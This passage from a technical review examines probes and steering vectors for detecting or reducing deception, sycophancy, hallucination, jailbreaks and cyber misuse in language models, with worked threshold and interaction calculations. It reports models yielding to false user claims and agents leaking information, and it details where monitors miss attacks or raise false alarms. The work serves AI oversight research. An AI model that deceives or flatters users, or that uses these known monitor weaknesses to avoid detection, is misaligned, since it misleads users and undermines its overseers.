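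In each test conversation, a user asked about one of 200 patient records, then insisted on a false answer with growing force, for example by claiming that a doctor had confirmed it. Without steering, MedGemma-1.5-4B accepted the false answer in 570 of 600 conversations. With steering, it held out longer in 551 conversations and gave in sooner in 12. Gemma-3-12B held out longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48. On ordinary questions, the detectors switched on only about 4% of the time for MedGemma and 2% for Gemma, and the answers hardly changed.

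But gating doesn't solve the problem of several concepts in one reply. When a message contains both a false claim and pressure, both detectors switch on and the vectors combine as before. The models did well in this situation, but both vectors were meant to keep the model to what the record says. The "hallucination" and "sycophancy" messages are also very similar, since in both the user insists on a false claim.

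Separate directions didn't guarantee separate effects here either. In Gemma, the two sets of vectors used mostly different attention heads and directions, yet they scored only 50 out of 100 for affecting behaviour separately, compared with 79 in MedGemma.

A gate also depends on a probe, so it can respond to the wrong concept. Tripathi and colleagues tested 100 cases in which the model's earlier answer was wrong and the user rightly asked it to check again. In MedGemma, the detector for false claims activated almost fully, averaging 0.993. The model wrongly rejected information from the record in only two cases, but the user never stated the correct answer. The model might resist more if the user did, which would be the same confusion of sycophantic and genuine agreement that Buchan found.

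### What the tests cover

| Method | Concepts | Checks beyond the intended effects |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular vectors (Bhandari and colleagues) | Big Five traits | The other four traits, fluency |
| Setting levels (Ogasawara and colleagues) | Power-seeking and similar traits, sycophancy with warmth | The other trait in each pair |
| MAT-Steer (Nguyen and colleagues) | Truthfulness, toxicity, bias, qualities such as helpfulness | Text quality, resistance to misleading passages |
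| K-Steering (Oozeer and colleagues) | Tones, debate styles | General knowledge |
| Conceptors (Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues) | Sentiment, depression, political views | Runaway text |
| Disentangled vectors (Hiramatsu and colleagues) | Medical and unsafe text | Similarity between the parts' effects |
| Gated steering (Tripathi and colleagues) | Hallucination, sycophancy | Ordinary answers, accepting correction |

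None of these methods has been tested on deception, sycophancy and harm together. MAT-Steer comes closest, with tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias, but a model can give a false answer without deceiving anyone. Its separate benchmarks also can't show what happens when all three problems appear in one reply. None of the studies tracked a range of behaviours comparable to the 67 in Ong and colleagues' work, so the newer methods may have side effects that nobody has measured.

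## How can a probe or steering vector be tested on combinations of concepts?

To find out how flattery affects a deception probe, a developer needs four kinds of replies: honest and plain, honest and flattering, deceptive and plain, and deceptive and flattering. Sycophancy here means praise, because sycophantic agreement is already deceptive. In the bond example, "Sharp question! But no, nobody guarantees it" is honest and flattering, while "Yes, the government guarantees it" is deceptive and plain.

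### A deception probe on four kinds of reply

Suppose the probe gives five replies of each kind these invented scores:

| Reply | Scores | Flagged above 40 | Flagged above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, plain | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Honest, flattering | 30, 38, 54, 66, 78 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Deceptive, plain | 50, 60, 70, 82, 90 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Deceptive, flattering | 75, 85, 95, 97, 99 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

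The deceptive reply scores higher in 93 of the 100 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.93, which would satisfy most developers. But a developer who had looked only at plain replies would have set the threshold between 25 and 50. A threshold of 40, for example, flags 60% of the honest, flattering replies.

The overall false-alarm rate can also hide this. If only one in twenty honest replies is flattering, the probe flags 3% of honest replies overall.

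Among the flattering replies alone, the probe still ranks most deceptive replies above the honest ones, with an AUROC of 24/25, or 0.96. But flattery raises the average score from 15 to 53 for honest replies and from 70 to 90 for deceptive ones. A threshold of 80 would suit the flattering replies, but it would miss three of the five blunt lies. The developer could use a different threshold for each group, but that requires a flattery detector that also works on lies.

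The most useful results are therefore the false-alarm rate for each honest row and the detection rate for each deceptive row. If a row has few natural examples, edits like Klein's, which change only the companion concept, can supply more.

### How many examples a threshold needs

Five replies of each kind are far too few to set a threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent honest replies. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is still above 5% is 0.95ᵐ, and keeping that chance to 5% or less requires

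m ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4

So the developer needs at least 59 honest replies, or 299 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. To control false alarms on flattering replies, all 59 have to be flattering. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, so Gao set no threshold for it. Even with enough replies, the threshold may still catch few lies.

The calculation assumes that future replies resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't. They trained linear probes in four models to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection flagged 12% to 26% of harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Some of this gap probably arose because the probes were trained on prompts from the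 same collection, which would have lowered the scores they gave to its harmless prompts.

Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts reduced false alarms to about 3–5%, but average detection across twelve types of attack fell from 95% to 71% in Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% in Vicuna. On one type of attack, the Llama 2 probe had an AUROC of 0.88 but caught only 0.2% of the prompts. The study shows that a threshold can fail badly when the harmless text changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a companion concept, because the two sets of harmless prompts differ in many ways.

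### Four runs for two steering vectors

For steering, the developer runs the same prompts four times: with neither vector, with vector A, with vector B and with both. Suppose A is meant to reduce deception and B to reduce flattery, and the runs give these invented results:

| Steering | False assurances | Excessive praise | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 50% | 98% |
| A | 30% | 40% | 96% |
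| B | 50% | 20% | 95% |
| Both | 35% | 14% | 70% |

The interaction is how far the combined result differs from what the separate effects would predict:

interaction = both − A − B + neither

For false assurances, the interaction is 35 − 30 − 50 + 60 = +15 percentage points. Alone, A lowers the rate by 30 points and B by 10, so if their effects added, using both would lower the rate from 60% to 20%. With both, it falls only to 35%, which is worse than using A alone. Since the aim is to reduce false assurances, a positive interaction means that the vectors partly undo each other, zero means that their effects add, and a negative interaction means that they work better together than expected.

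For praise, the interaction is 14 − 40 − 20 + 50 = +4 points. This may only reflect the use of percentage points, because once B has cut praise to 20%, A has less left to remove. In log-odds, the interaction for praise is close to zero (−0.02), while the interaction for false assurances is still +0.63. A developer should choose the scale before running the test. Percentages are the natural choice for estimating how many users will see a bad reply.

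The last column affects the interpretation more, because garbled replies usually contain neither praise nor false assurances, so garbling can look like success. If none of the garbled replies here contain praise, 21% of the coherent replies are flattering with B alone and 20% with both vectors. The apparent improvement from 20% to 14% therefore comes almost entirely from garbling. For false assurances, the rate among coherent replies is 31% with A alone and 50% with both. These rates could still mislead, because the prompts that still get coherent replies may be the easier ones.

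An interaction is also noisier than any of the four rates used to calculate it. With 100 independent replies per run, the interaction for false assurances has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so a result of +15 points could be chance. With 400 replies per run, the standard error is about 5 points.

Finally, the developer has to test whether the flattery vector's direction matters, or whether adding any second vector of that size would have caused the same problems. The usual control replaces B with random vectors of the same length. If A plus a random vector also leaves false assurances at 35% and garbles a quarter of the replies, the problem is probably the total strength of the steering, and reducing it might help. If the random vectors do no harm, the conflict is more specific to A and B.

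Random vectors may be too weak a control, though, since the ones Ong and colleagues used hardly changed the model's behaviour. A vector of the same length for an unrelated concept, such as past tense, would be a stronger control.

### Which combinations to test

Ten concepts form 45 pairs, but they can be present or absent in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Collecting 59 replies for each combination would require 60,416 in total.

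Covering only the pairs takes far fewer combinations, because each fully labelled reply counts towards all 45. Six well-chosen combinations are enough for every pair of concepts to appear in all four ways, but a developer who found an error couldn't tell from those six which pair had caused it. Estimating a baseline, ten single effects and 45 pairwise effects takes at least 56 combinations. Even then, the test could miss problems that arise only when three concepts occur together, as in the investor reply. One compromise is to use the single and pairwise results to predict the scores of combinations of three or more concepts, then check the predictions on a random sample.

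*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector to recognize 23 concepts, including sycophancy, threats and payment methods. Each training example was meant to contain only one concept, because covering every combination would have been impractical. Logical rules then combine the concepts it detects. For example, the rule for conversations that feed a user's delusions requires conspiratorial content together with sycophancy, emotional engagement or pretending to be human.

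The rules worked well on nine kinds of misuse, with an average AUROC of 0.99 and almost no false alarms on related harmless conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues also report that two or more concepts were active on the same token in 54% of dialogues, and they take this as evidence that the detector can separate overlapping concepts. But the detector itself produced that count, which would also go up if sycophancy set off the detector for emotional engagement. Checking this would require independent labels for both concepts. The false-alarm rate also didn't stay low on every dataset, since the system flagged 8.8% of conversations from one general collection and 0.8% from another.

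If only some pairs of concepts can be tested, it makes sense to start with those most common in real use, because a high false-alarm rate on a common kind of reply affects the most people. Rare pairs are also worth testing if missing them would be dangerous. A pair is more suspect if its concepts are correlated in the training data or their directions overlap. For steering, large changes in behaviour in measurements like Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix are a better guide to which pairs to test than similar directions.

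After fixing one combination, the developer should test the others again. Tehabsim and colleagues also studied a detector that compares each prompt with stored harmless and harmful examples. In Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of one type of attack. Replacing some of the stored harmful examples with ones resembling that attack raised its detection to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven types from 79% to 73%. In Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the other types from 47% to about 10% and also lowered detection of the targeted attack.

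### When people disagree about the label

Suppose the investor asks whether the bond is safe. The assistant replies that the issuer has never missed a payment, but doesn't mention that the issuer filed for bankruptcy yesterday. The reply is true, so it isn't a lie by von Klinski and colleagues' definition and belongs with the honest replies. Natarajan and colleagues count concealment and partial truth as deception, so they would probably put it with the deceptive replies.

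A few replies with disputed labels can change the result a lot. Suppose a test has 100 replies labelled honest, 10 of which mislead without stating anything false. If the probe flags 8 of those 10 and 2 of the other 90, its false-alarm rate is 10% with the disputed replies and 2.2% without them. The developer could report the disputed replies as a separate group so that readers can apply their own definition of honesty.

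Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, left unclear passages out altogether. They had a language model label passages by working through a series of policy questions. When the model was uncertain, it could follow more than one branch, and a passage was labeled and used in training or evaluation only if all the branches led to the same answer. This gives cleaner labels, but live use will include unclear passages, so the probe's measured accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

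Probes can apparently detect some deception that involves no false statement. Natarajan and colleagues' evasion probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on conversations designed to test evasion. But many of their other probes also did well on the same conversations, and the prompts told the model whether to be evasive. So the result doesn't show that the probe would catch the assistant leaving out the bankruptcy without being told to.

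### Running several probes side by side

Five probes that each flag 1% of honest replies will produce more than 1% false alarms together. If their errors are independent, the share of honest replies with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The share is 1% if the probes all make errors on the same replies and 5% if no two make an error on the same reply, so independent errors are close to the worst case.

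Setting each probe's threshold at 0.2% would keep the total at or below 1% however the errors are related. But confirming a rate of 0.2% takes at least 1,497 honest replies by Gao's formula. Setting the thresholds together is more efficient. Alfano and colleagues use separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's responses, and shift both by the same amount until the two together flag at most 5% of harmless sessions.

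Correlated probes give fewer false alarms in total, but those false alarms can be concentrated on one kind of input. If all five probes respond to flattery, they will flag the same honest compliments, and the table will have another row with a high false-alarm rate even though the overall rate is low.

Probes also tend to miss the same cases. Suppose two probes each miss 20% of lies. If their misses are independent, only 4% of lies get past both, but if they miss the same lies, 20% do. Natarajan and colleagues' probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies give very similar scores, so running all three might add little protection. A developer has to measure the overlap separately on honest and deceptive replies, since probes could agree on one kind of reply but not the other.

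Long conversations multiply false alarms in the same way, because a single probe runs many times. Gao calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm on each check becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten independent checks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests probes on AI agents that may leak information. When the threshold allowed alarms on about 5% of harmless steps, a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak had at least one alarm. With a stricter threshold that allowed alarms in only 5% of harmless episodes, the probes caught about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak.

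### Thresholds in probes built for live use

Kramár and colleagues' main experiments with probes for Gemini cover only cyber misuse and don't combine it with deception or sycophancy. They do include the important combination of a harmless request and a suspicious topic, such as a question about how attackers breached Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in 2017.

The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted error, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They explain that attacks are rare, so a system must almost never flag ordinary users, while an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. However, the harmless security questions had no influence on the threshold, because the data used to choose it contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks.

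The false-alarm rates on the test data differ accordingly:

| Probe | Ordinary coding prompts | Harmless security questions | Harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% |

A developer who checked only ordinary prompts would see little difference between these two probes. The conversations may be harder partly because they are longer, since the linear probe uses the highest value its moving average reaches anywhere in the text. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 60 of these conversations, but sampling error can't explain a gap this large. These rates come from test sets, and Kramár and colleagues don't report how often the deployed probes raise false alarms.

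Alfano and colleagues found similar differences between sources when testing a probe they designed for live monitoring of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions from an outside collection, 2.5% of the researchers' own synthetic sessions, 6.9% of sessions from deployment data and 19.3% of harmless sessions from the security company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan estimate had a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

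Their tests don't combine cyber misuse with deception or sycophancy either, but they do show how often a probe flags harmless text near harmful text. At the same thresholds, the probe flagged 0.8% of passages in completely harmless sessions and 21% of the passages labelled harmless in sessions that also contained harmful ones. Part of the increase could be spillover, because the probe carries information forward from earlier in the conversation. But when the researchers read the flagged passages, many seemed to be harmful, so some of the apparent false alarms are probably labelling errors.
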